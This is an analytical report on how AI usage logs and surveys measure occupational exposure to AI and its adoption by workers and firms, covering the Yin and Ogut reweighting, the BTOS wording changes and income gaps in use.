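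BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, last updated in August 2026, combine Anthropic's measure with Microsoft's applicability score and three theoretical ratings. TechInformed reported that 206 of 831 occupations fall in the highest category. Because the categories are partly based on Anthropic's measure, agreement between them and Anthropic's figures would not be independent confirmation. BLS warns that neither Anthropic's nor Microsoft's usage data directly show whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job.

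### Is the person doing a lawyer's task a lawyer?

OpenAI has tested how often the task matches the person's job. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, analysed over 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight groups of occupations. The users had given their roles when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, but the messages came from their individual accounts. A model matched each message to an O*NET work activity, which the researchers compared with the sender's job.

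The study classified 61.5% of the messages as generic tasks, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. Another 21.8% belonged to the sender's own occupation and 16.8% to a different one. The headline figure of 43.5% is the share of non-generic messages that belonged to a different occupation. That share was 77% for customer experience staff, 75% for designers and 56% for legal workers.

An index that infers occupations from tasks would credit every engineering message to engineers, but people in other occupations send some of them. Engineering tasks made up 7.4% of messages from people in the other seven groups. Suppose engineers send 100 of every 1,000 work messages. The other 900 would then include about 67 engineering messages. Engineers themselves would send at most about 82, because 18.5% of their messages concern other fields and some of the rest are generic. Non-engineers would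 therefore send at least 45% of the engineering messages.

The 43.5% figure is probably too high as a measure of people taking on other people's jobs. "Communicate with government agencies" counts as a legal task, but plenty of people write to a government office without needing a lawyer. A labelling error can also place an ordinary message in another occupation. However, Chin and Richmond left out tasks from fields beyond the eight, such as healthcare, which may lower the figure.

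OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios in *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) that job boundaries are "likely already becoming more flexible due to AI". OpenAI's study can't confirm this because it has no earlier period for comparison, and marketers, for example, may always have done some design and calculated their own budgets. The study found that 18.9% of typical users' messages in small workplaces concerned another occupation, compared with 16.3% in workplaces with more than 100 ChatGPT accounts. This fits the idea that people use AI when they have no specialist to ask, but the pattern did not hold among the heaviest users.

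OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives contract review as an example, and for this task it matters a lot who is asking. Suppose a café owner needs to understand a new lease, and a lawyer would charge $500 to review it.

If the lawyer uses AI to do the review in one hour instead of three, the lawyer saves two hours, or the client saves money if the fee falls. If the owner would have hired the lawyer but uses a chatbot instead, she saves $500, the lawyer loses that income, and she risks the chatbot missing a clause. If she could never have afforded the lawyer, she gains a better understanding of the lease, and the lawyer loses nothing.

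A task-based index would classify all three conversations as legal work. Fan and Nguyen's method would value the time saved in each at a legal wage and count it as a gain to a highly paid occupation, even though the whole gain in the last conversation went to someone who couldn't afford $500.

Google's data suggest that many people also use AI this way outside work. The share of non-work conversations about government services and civic obligations was almost twenty times the share of time people spend on them. Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government consultations took place outside office hours.

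Neither company knows what these people would have done otherwise. Chin and Richmond could not see whether a user would have managed without AI or whether a specialist checked the result. Researchers would have to ask a café owner whether she stopped paying a lawyer or never had one.

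## Can one company's users stand for the whole workforce?

Claude is popular with programmers, so any score built from Claude conversations will rank programming high partly for that reason. Economists nevertheless use such scores in employment studies as though they were fixed features of each occupation. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that replacing one company's data with another's changes the estimated effect of AI on jobs. Its warning about relying on one company's data is sound, but its proposed correction has serious weaknesses.

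### The representation ratio

Yin and Ogut divide an occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of employment. A ratio of 1 means the occupation appears on the platform in proportion to its size. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 32% of Claude.ai conversations and 3.4% of American employment, so their ratio is about 9.4. Food preparation and serving jobs make up 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, so their ratio is about 0.08.

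| Occupational group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude.ai conversations | Ratio, Claude.ai | Ratio, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32% | 9.4 | 15 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Transport and moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

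The conversation shares come from the February sample that Anthropic published in March, although Anthropic's own figure for computing was slightly higher, at 35%.

The ratio compares tasks with people. Because most conversations filed under education come from people doing coursework, a ratio of 2.3 doesn't mean that teachers are keen users of Claude.

A high ratio can also reflect a real difference in use. Anthropic found that American states with more computer and mathematical professionals use Claude more, and this finding doesn't depend on guessing anyone's job from a conversation. In a national survey from late 2024 that Yin and Ogut use as a check, 55% of computing workers had used AI at work, compared with 10% of food preparation workers. Computing workers were about six times as likely to have used AI at work, but their ratio is about 120 times as high. The rest of the gap must come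 from other sources, such as how often people use AI, a preference for Claude over other products, and conversations that the classifier assigned to the wrong occupation.

Collecting more conversations would give a more precise figure for Claude's users, but it would not make them more representative of the workforce. With a random sample of one million, the margin of error on computing's 32% share is about 0.1 percentage points, and with ten million it would be about 0.03. Either way, that share is 29 points above computing's share of jobs.

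### How a skewed score distorts an estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much employment changes when an occupation's true exposure to AI rises by one point. Nobody can observe true exposure, so the researcher uses a score from platform data instead. Yin and Ogut show that, even with unlimited data, the estimate will settle at

**estimated effect = β × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)**

Here β is the true effect, and λ is how many points the platform score rises, on average, when true exposure rises by one unit. The last term, κ, compares the variation in true exposure with the variation in the rest of the score, so a high κ means little noise.

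In the invented case below, the true effect is −1, κ is 9, and true exposure has a standard deviation of one point.

| λ | Estimated effect per point of the score | Estimated effect per standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −0.83 |
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| 2 | −0.49 | −0.99 |

When λ is 2, the platform exaggerates the differences between occupations. The same fall in employment is spread over twice as many points, so each point seems to matter about half as much as it does. When λ is 0.5, the platform understates the differences, and each point seems to matter more than it does. Ordinary random error, by contrast, could only push the estimate towards zero.

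The last column matters because Yin and Ogut, like many economists, report effects per standard deviation. This removes most of the distortion from λ, and the estimates differ much less. The remaining distortion depends on how closely the score follows true exposure. If the score doesn't also reflect something else that affected employment, as their derivation assumes, an imperfect score can make the effect look too small but never too large.

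This makes their main result, that correcting the scores makes the estimated effects smaller, harder to interpret. Under their own assumptions, a smaller effect per standard deviation would mean that the corrected score measures exposure less well. Alternatively, the original score may have measured something unrelated to AI.

### Ten scores, one regression

Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million person-year records from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, covering 553 occupations from 2015 to 2024. They compared how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations, adjusting for factors such as age, education and state. They ran the same analysis with ten different exposure scores.

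Three of the scores are versions of observed exposure, a measure by Anthropic's economists of how much of a job users already do with Claude. Five are each occupation's share of conversations on Claude.ai or the API at different dates. The last two come from Microsoft's Copilot score. The table shows seven of the ten scores, with the estimated change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for each standard deviation increase in exposure.

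| Exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai shares, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai shares, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| API shares, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

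Leaving out the reweighted scores, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. A researcher using Anthropic's data from December 2024 would therefore find an effect about half as large as one using the data from February 2026, even though both studied the same workers in the same years.

Some of the disagreement between the scores comes from how the researchers built them, since a share of conversations is different from a measure of observed exposure. The comparison is also imperfect because not every score covers every occupation, so the number of usable records varied from 8.6 million to 12.3 million.

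Yin and Ogut calculated observed exposure separately from Claude.ai and API data. With Claude.ai data from February 2026, more exposed occupations lost employment (−0.076), while with API data they gained it (+0.055). The signs also differed between the two sources in both earlier samples. Yin and Ogut attribute this to the two sources having different users, since Anthropic classifies both kinds of record the same way.

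The result is weaker than "opposite signs" suggests. None of the three positive estimates for the API is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimates from the plain API shares in the table above are negative. Labelling errors may also differ between the channels, even with the same classifier, because each API record gave it only a single request and reply to work with.

The pandemic is a bigger problem. Without 2020 and 2021, the estimate for observed exposure shrinks from −0.139 to −0.003. A likely reason is that restaurants, shops and other workplaces with little AI use lost many jobs in the pandemic and then recovered. Including those years makes less exposed occupations appear to do unusually well after 2022, so more exposed ones look worse by comparison.

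The paper also gives conflicting results on whether employment in more and less exposed occupations moved in parallel before 2022, as the method requires. Yin and Ogut first report that all seven scores they tested pass this check, but later that six of the ten fail it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the results depend on the platform than that AI reduced employment by any particular amount.

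### What reweighting does, and what it assumes

Reweighting counts under-represented groups more and over-represented groups less, so that a sample matches the population. Yin and Ogut do this by dividing each occupation's score by its representation ratio. This shrinks the estimated effect for observed exposure by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010. For Copilot, whose score matches the distribution of employment more closely, the effect shrinks by 42%. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted figures as the ends of a range that contains the true effect.

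Yin and Ogut also applied the method to the link between observed exposure and official forecasts of job growth. Anthropic's economists had found that each extra standard deviation of exposure went with 0.70 percentage points less forecast growth over a decade. After reweighting, the figure was 0.38. When Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with other measures, the result ranged from 1.50 points less growth with Copilot's score to 1.74 points more with ChatGPT data. The ChatGPT figures are crude because the public data has only one value for each broad group of occupations.

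The range contains the true effect only if selection within occupations distorts the results in the same direction as selection between them. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that current data can't confirm this. The assumption is plausible if early users in every occupation choose the tasks where AI helps most. But programmers have been moving their coding from Claude.ai to Claude Code, so the chat data may over-count computing as a whole while leaving out the computing tasks that rely most on AI. The two distortions would then run in opposite directions, and the true effect could lie outside the range.

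Dividing by very small ratios also magnifies errors. Transport jobs have 8.9% of employment and about 0.2% of conversations, so reweighting multiplies their score by roughly 44. If the classifier wrongly added or removed one conversation in 2,000, the multiplier could be from 36 to 59.

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes a score rises in proportion to an occupation's presence on the platform, which observed exposure does not. A task counts towards observed exposure once it has appeared often enough, and further conversations add nothing. Computing's observed exposure is 33%, and dividing that by 9.4 would give about 3.5%, as though AI were barely used in programming. After Yin and Ogut's reweighting, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, instead of statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. The newly top-ranked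 occupations are very large, which suggests that the ranking partly reflects how many people do a job. For scores that are simply shares of conversations, Yin and Ogut note that reweighting leaves only the occupation's share of employment.

Reweighting also relies on the classifier to assign each conversation to an occupation. If a marketer asks Claude to fix a web page, the conversation counts towards computing. Reweighting then gives it less weight, as it does programmers' conversations, without counting the marketer's use towards marketing. Chin and Richmond, who knew the jobs of the ChatGPT users they studied, found that marketing tasks made up an average of 8.9% of messages from people in the other seven groups, an even higher share than for engineering.

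Labelling every user's job correctly would solve only part of the problem, because people in the same job differ so much. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, and found that a worker's detailed occupation explained less than a fifth of the variation in who used AI at work. A sample with the right number of programmers would still include only programmers who had chosen Claude, and the logs contain no data on those who hadn't.

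Whether to reweight depends on the research question. Yin and Ogut define exposure as the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with, so they treat differences in who actually uses AI as a distortion. In a study of who benefits, those differences are part of the answer, and reweighting would remove them.

### Who would get the retraining money?

Yin and Ogut imagine a $10 billion fund for retraining workers affected by AI and compare two ways to divide it among occupations, by share of Claude.ai conversations or by share of employment. They calculate that using conversations instead of employment would move $3.87 billion, or 39% of the fund, from middle-wage jobs such as sales, transport and production to occupations with above-median wages where more than 60% of workers have a bachelor's degree.

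Based on the shares in the first table, computing would receive $3.2 billion under the first rule and $340 million under the second. Food preparation would receive $70 million under the first and $880 million under the second. Conversation shares would be a poor guide to need, since dividing money by them would favor the people who already use AI most.

The second rule doesn't measure need either, because it takes no account of AI and would give the same amounts whatever the reason for retraining. A sensible rule would combine the number of workers in each occupation with evidence of how likely they are to lose work, and neither set of shares provides that evidence.

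### Do the platforms agree with one another?

Bick and colleagues compared public data from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot with their own survey. In the survey, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. They then sorted the answers and conversations into the same 332 work activities.

The three platforms and the survey differed widely. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.38 between ChatGPT and Claude, 0.26 between ChatGPT and Copilot, and 0.08 between Claude and Copilot. No platform's correlation with the survey was above 0.34. The ten largest activities accounted for 46% to 61% of use on the platforms but only 22% in the survey.

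| Work activity | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Worker survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Gather information | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Direct an organisation's operations | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from classifying conversations without knowing the user's job. If an economics professor asks for help finding data for a research project, the O*NET task would be researching a topic, because that is the task listed for professors. A classifier given only the conversation is more likely to assign "analyze data", which belongs to other occupations. The same problem affects editing on a large scale, since only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it.

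The survey is an imperfect standard. It counts everyone who uses AI for a task equally, whether they have one conversation a month or fifty a day, and it leaves out tasks beyond each occupation's top ten. The data also come from different periods. The Copilot conversations date from 2024 and the Claude data were published in March 2025, so some of the gap may reflect change over time.

The sources agree more when the categories are broader. With nine kinds of work instead of 332, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rises to 0.94, and their correlations with the survey rise to nearly 0.6. Copilot still matches none of the others well. Claims about broad kinds of work are therefore safer than claims about single tasks, but they can still depend on the platform.

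Another possible remedy is to combine platforms. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) averages exposure scores from Claude and ChatGPT. Yin and Ogut show that this can reduce the distortion if the platforms have different biases, but it won't remove it. In the table, the average of ChatGPT and Claude for designing computer systems is 8.6%, still more than four times the survey's figure. The 2025 ChatGPT data in the careers paper were also less detailed than its Claude data, with public figures for only 41 broad activities, compared with 17,659 tasks for Claude.

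### What the logs are good for

The companies are fairly open about these limits. Chin and Richmond write that their sample does not represent the American workforce and that a message is not an hour of work or a finished project. They also warn against applying their results to ChatGPT Enterprise, which has different users. Message counts can be misleading within enterprise accounts too. TechInformed reported on an OpenAI study of business customers in which many users did legal, financial and market research tasks but sent relatively few messages for them.

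Logs still provide better evidence about active users than surveys can. Bick and colleagues could ask each worker about only ten tasks, and their survey had about 5,000 respondents per wave, so most occupations had few respondents. A company can examine millions of conversations a month and notice a new use within days. Yin and Ogut agree that logs are informative about what people do with AI once they use it. Logs are much less informative about workers whom AI replaces. A translator who loses her job stops sending work conversations, and the data can't distinguish her from someone who lost interest.

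Bick and colleagues show how to combine usage logs with surveys. If each use of AI takes about the same number of conversations, the overall gain in productivity is the share of work that uses AI multiplied by the average gain across conversations. Suppose half of work conversations are about writing, where AI raises productivity by 20%, and half are about programming, where the gain is 40%. The average gain is then 30%. If people use AI for 10% of all work, productivity across the economy rises by 3%, or by 1.5% if they use it for 5%. The logs show the split between writing and programming, but measuring the share of all work that uses AI requires a survey that includes non-users.

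## How many workers and firms use AI, and why do surveys disagree?

The US Census Bureau finds that about a quarter of American firms use AI. In a national survey of workers, about 40% say they use generative AI for their jobs. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives implies that 78% of employees work at firms that use some form of AI. Much of the disagreement arises because these surveys count different things. Some remains after adjusting for that, because firms and workers seem to give different accounts of the same workplaces.

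### The surveys and their latest figures

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) has by far the largest sample, 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees. The bureau contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each firm is contacted every 12 weeks. The core question is whether the business used AI in any of its business functions in the last two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

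Bick and colleagues ask workers instead, using the Real-Time Population Survey that they compared with chat logs. Every quarter, they survey 5,000 to 6,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online and ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In August 2026, 40.5% said yes, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

That was down from 45.2% in May, the highest figure in the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). The share of all work hours spent using generative AI also fell to 5.3%, from 6.3% in May (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If each wave had 3,500 employed respondents, chance alone would rarely move the adoption rate by more than about 2.3 points, so the fall is probably not just sampling error. A change in who joined the online sample could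 still explain it.

Other polling from the same months found an increase. In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, Edelman reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Both results could be right if regular users were using AI more, including outside work, while some occasional users at work stopped. One survey wave isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

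In its November 2025 Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Atlanta Fed asked 1,032 executives which of seven kinds of AI their firms used, including text generation, robotics and autonomous vehicles. The results are weighted by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as one with ten. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note comparing the three American surveys, reports that on this weighting 78% of firms used some form of AI and 54% used language models.

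Central banks and researchers asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Australia had the lowest rate, 59%, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

New Zealand's official Survey of Business Operations 2026, which nearly 10,000 businesses completed, found that 52% were using AI and another 18% planned to, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). This is about twice the BTOS rate, but the two surveys differ in their questions and samples, so the gap doesn't show that AI use is more common among businesses in New Zealand than in the United States.

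| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | US firms with employees | Firms that used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US executives | Employees at firms that use any of seven kinds of AI | 78% (November 2025) |
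| Survey of Business Operations | New Zealand businesses | Businesses that use AI | 52% (2026) |

### Counting firms or counting the people who work in them

In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have 10 workers each, one has 110, and only the largest uses AI. A survey that counts every firm equally would report that 10% of firms use AI. A survey that weights firms by employment would report 55%, because the large firm employs 110 of the 200 workers. If only 30 people at that firm use AI, a survey of workers would report 15%.

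Similarly, in the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen's figures. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began a supplement to BTOS with more detailed questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the bureau's working paper on the results, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

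Allen compared 18% from BTOS with 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, and thought that the mix of firms and the unit of analysis probably explained more of the gap than anything else. Weighting seems to explain less than Allen thought, since the 32% figure closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. The other 46 points must come from who answered and what the surveys asked.

The type of AI counted explains some of the remaining gap between the surveys. In the executive survey, 78% of employees work at firms that use AI, and 54% work at firms that use language models. The lower figure is the better measure of how far chatbots have spread, and it is still 22 points above the weighted BTOS result.

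### Managers and workers describe different workplaces

Employment weighting counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including people who never use it, so the result should be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI. In the invented economy, the two figures are 55% and 15%. The executive survey's 54% fits this, since it is higher than the 41% of workers who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs.

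The BTOS figure doesn't fit, because 32% is below 41%. It is below even the 35% of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week. The supplement also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and firms with 41% of employment said yes. But for 35% of all workers to be weekly users, about 86% of the people at those firms would have to use AI every week, which is hard to believe.

Surveys may disagree partly because the person filling in a Census form doesn't know what colleagues do. About 10% to 11% of respondents answer "do not know", and others who don't know may simply answer no. Employees also use chatbots without telling their managers. Allen doubts that this hidden use is still a major cause of the disagreement, because executives themselves report so much AI use. But executives who take part in the Atlanta Fed's survey may be better informed than the people who answer for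 the firms in BTOS.

The worker survey's estimate could also be too high, because people who answer surveys online may be more comfortable with new software than other workers. The survey is also meant to represent all workers, including those in government, whom a survey of businesses misses.

Executives have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI, because leaders now face pressure to show that they are using it. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, many firms worried about security, and a manager might have preferred not to mention AI. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives have the best view of how AI affects their firms, but the use that executives report can be very light. Those in their survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

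BTOS has a large sample but a low response rate. In a poster on the supplement, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report about 117,000 responses, around 10% of the businesses contacted. If, as an extreme case, firms that use AI were twice as likely to reply as firms that don't, an 18% rate among respondents would mean a true rate of about 10%.

### A jump that was not growth

Until November 2025, BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau chose this wording to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

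Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, puts the rate at about 10% before the survey's wording changed and 18% after. Under the old wording, the rate rose by 3.9 points in the whole year to September 2025, so growth can't explain a rise of eight points in a few weeks. The change had the largest proportional effect in industries with physical production. Manufacturing's rate rose by 159% when the wording changed, compared with 47% in professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting. Joining the two series would make it look as though manufacturers had suddenly more than doubled their use of AI.

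Growth within the new series is easier to trust because the wording didn't change. The rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. An accurate chart would show the old and new series as separate lines with a gap between them.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the Census Bureau's form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name has had no obvious effect so far. However, the bureau also replaced the question's examples, which had included machine learning and voice recognition, with new ones that include marketing, coding and customer service. The unfamiliar name could lower the count while the more recognisable examples raise it, and the results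 would show only the net effect.

Even within a single survey, a small difference in wording can change the results. In the supplement, 18% of firms said they used AI in a business function, but 23% said their workers used it in their tasks. Some firms reported only one of the two. A manager may not count an employee's use of a chatbot to shorten a report as the business using AI.

### How recently, and how often?

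The share of workers who "use AI" depends heavily on the period a survey asks about. The Real-Time Population Survey asks the same people about several periods. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, 35% said they had used it in the previous week, and 12% said they had used it every day that week.

*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a lower figure from a study by Gallup and two partner organisations, in which 28% of American employees said they used AI at least weekly. This question differs slightly from the one about the previous week, since someone who used AI once last week may not describe it as a weekly habit. Comparing the answers to these two questions is still fairer than comparing 28% with 41%.

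We also learn little from a yes answer about how much of a job involves AI. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. The August figure of 5.3% of all work hours works out to about 13% of a typical user's hours, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week.

### Which firms use AI, and for what

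Larger firms are more likely to say they use AI. Willison's chart averages six successive BTOS results up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to 19 employees. This may be because younger firms are both smaller and more active users of AI, but the published data don't separate age from size.

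The gap in reported AI use between large and small firms is hard to interpret because a large firm has more workers who might use AI. Suppose every worker had a 2% chance of using AI in a way that their firm would report. About 10% of five-person firms would then have at least one such user, compared with 99% of 250-person firms. A higher rate among large firms therefore doesn't show that their employees use AI more or gain more from it.

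Sectors differ even more than size groups. Allen's figures from late 2025 allow a comparison between firms and workers.

| Sector | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI (Real-Time Population Survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

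The two surveys give very different rates of AI use but rank sectors in almost the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the rate for any one sector. Use is higher still among very large firms in high-use sectors, with 50% to 60% of those in information, professional services and finance using AI in the supplement.

Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions. Of these AI-using firms, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common functions, which helps explain why the old BTOS question measured so little use.

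The tasks are similarly narrow. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% said they used it for writing or editing, about half for searching for information, and a similar share for analysing documents. Two thirds of firms using AI said it only helped with tasks, without replacing existing ones or creating new ones. Most firms that had used AI to replace tasks said it had replaced a small number.

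### What Claude users say they gain

The surveys above rely on what respondents remember about their AI use. Anthropic tried to avoid this in its 2026 Economic Index Survey by linking the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their own usage records. The records were a random sample of up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. Researchers can use them to compare what people say about AI with how they use it.

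The respondents differ from the American workforce. About 30% had computing jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Managers made up 23%, compared with 7% of workers, even though few sessions involve management tasks. The survey went to a random sample of Claude users, but people chose whether to answer, and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. The published results don't show how much of the gender imbalance comes from who uses Claude and how much from who replied.

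The imbalance affects the averages because the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation. If half of the respondents had been women, the average share would have been about three points lower.

Most said AI had improved their work, with 86% reporting gains in speed, 82% in the range of things they could do and 69% in quality. Fewer, 27%, had saved money on services they would otherwise have bought. In addition, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% thought it had made their skills more valuable.

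These percentages are weak evidence of how much people gain from AI, mainly because those who gained least had probably stopped using it before the survey. Suppose 100 people try Claude and 40 give up because they don't find it useful. If 52 of the remaining 60 report a gain, the survey shows 87%, although only 52% of the people who tried Claude benefited. Excluding infrequent users makes this problem worse. Respondents also had to guess how their work would have gone without AI, and some may have wanted to please the company surveying them.

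The percentages don't show the size of the gains either. Someone who saves five minutes a week and someone who saves a day can both report working faster. The Real-Time Population Survey's August estimate of time saved was 2.1% of all work hours, or about two hours a week for each user who works 40 hours. This estimate also relies on workers' own judgement, but the survey's sample includes people who rarely use AI.

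Reported gains also depend on what "productivity" means to the respondent. Among New Zealand businesses that use AI, almost 60% said it had increased worker productivity. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about sales per employee, 89% said AI had had no effect over the past three years. Since 69% of firms used AI, at most about one adopter in six could have seen any change. Both results could be accurate if employees finish tasks faster but their firms don't sell more.

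The link to usage records is most useful for comparing Claude users with one another. Those who delegated more to Claude were more likely to say that AI had raised the value of their skills, and about as likely as other users to say they were learning. This could be because delegating helps people or because enthusiasts delegate more. Adjusting for how long people had used Claude.ai barely changed Anthropic's estimates of how delegation relates to their job expectations, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. Anthropic also warns that skills can erode while people report learning more.

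Respondents thought AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's observed exposure scores suggest. This may be partly because the survey reached heavy users and because few people do every task that O*NET lists for their occupation. Workers with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The experienced workers may know more about what their jobs involve, or do harder work.

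Even with usage records linked to survey answers, Anthropic has only its users' own reports of any effect on their output or pay, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard could check Danish workers' earnings in tax records.

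## Do people with higher incomes use AI more, or use it better?

In the United States, people in higher-income households use AI more, and the gap in frequent use at work has widened since 2023. The evidence that they also use it better is much weaker. Neither question can be settled from chatbot logs, which don't include users' incomes, so this section draws on studies that have information about people's incomes or jobs.

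### How large is the income gap?

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) analyses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households had let Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, install tracking software on their home computers in return for free software and similar rewards. Comscore also records each household's income and the age of its head. The researchers used the November 2022 values for both, so ChatGPT could not have affected which group a household was in. They also reweighted the panel, which had too few middle-income households.

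| Households that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Income gap | 4.9 points | 7.0 points |
| Younger | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Older | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Age gap | 7.8 points | 13.5 points |

Blank and colleagues describe the income gap as widening. The gap did grow in percentage points, but the ratio between high- and low-income households fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Both can happen when one group adopts a product later than another. By the end of 2024, low-income households had just passed the level that high-income households had reached a year earlier, so they were about ten months behind. Older households were more than a year behind younger ones.

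The measure counts a household that opened ChatGPT once, and it misses phones and work computers. If poorer households rely more on phones, the figures exaggerate the income gap. Leaving out work computers probably makes the gap look smaller, because better-paid jobs involve more AI use.

In more recent data on work, the gap between income groups has widened by any measure. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a panel of 33,743 American workers whom Gallup surveyed repeatedly from 2023 to early 2026. In 2023, between 8% and 11% of workers in most income groups used AI at least a few times a week. By the first quarter of 2026, the share was 46% in households earning $180,000 or more, 33% in those earning $120,000 to $180,000, and 26% in those earning $90,000 to $120,000. It was about 20% in households earning less than $90,000, and hardly lower in those earning less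 than $48,000.

Most of the widening therefore came from the top income group moving further ahead. Occasional use differs much less by income, so the gap is mainly in how many people use AI habitually. However, these are household incomes, so a low-paid worker with a well-paid spouse counts as high-income.

### Is it income, or the jobs that come with it?

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers online in May and June 2025 and weighted the answers to match the workforce by occupation, age and gender. About 52% had used generative AI for work, and 37% had done so in the previous week. Use rose with income. The researchers then estimated how strongly each characteristic was associated with use, holding the others constant, including occupation and industry.

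| Comparison | Difference in use of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Men and women | 6.7 points higher for men |
| Workers in their 20s and in their 50s | 31.6 points higher for those in their 20s |
| Four-year degree and high school | 12.8 points higher with a degree |
| Doctorate and high school | 33.3 points higher with a doctorate |
| One worker earning twice as much as another | No clear difference |

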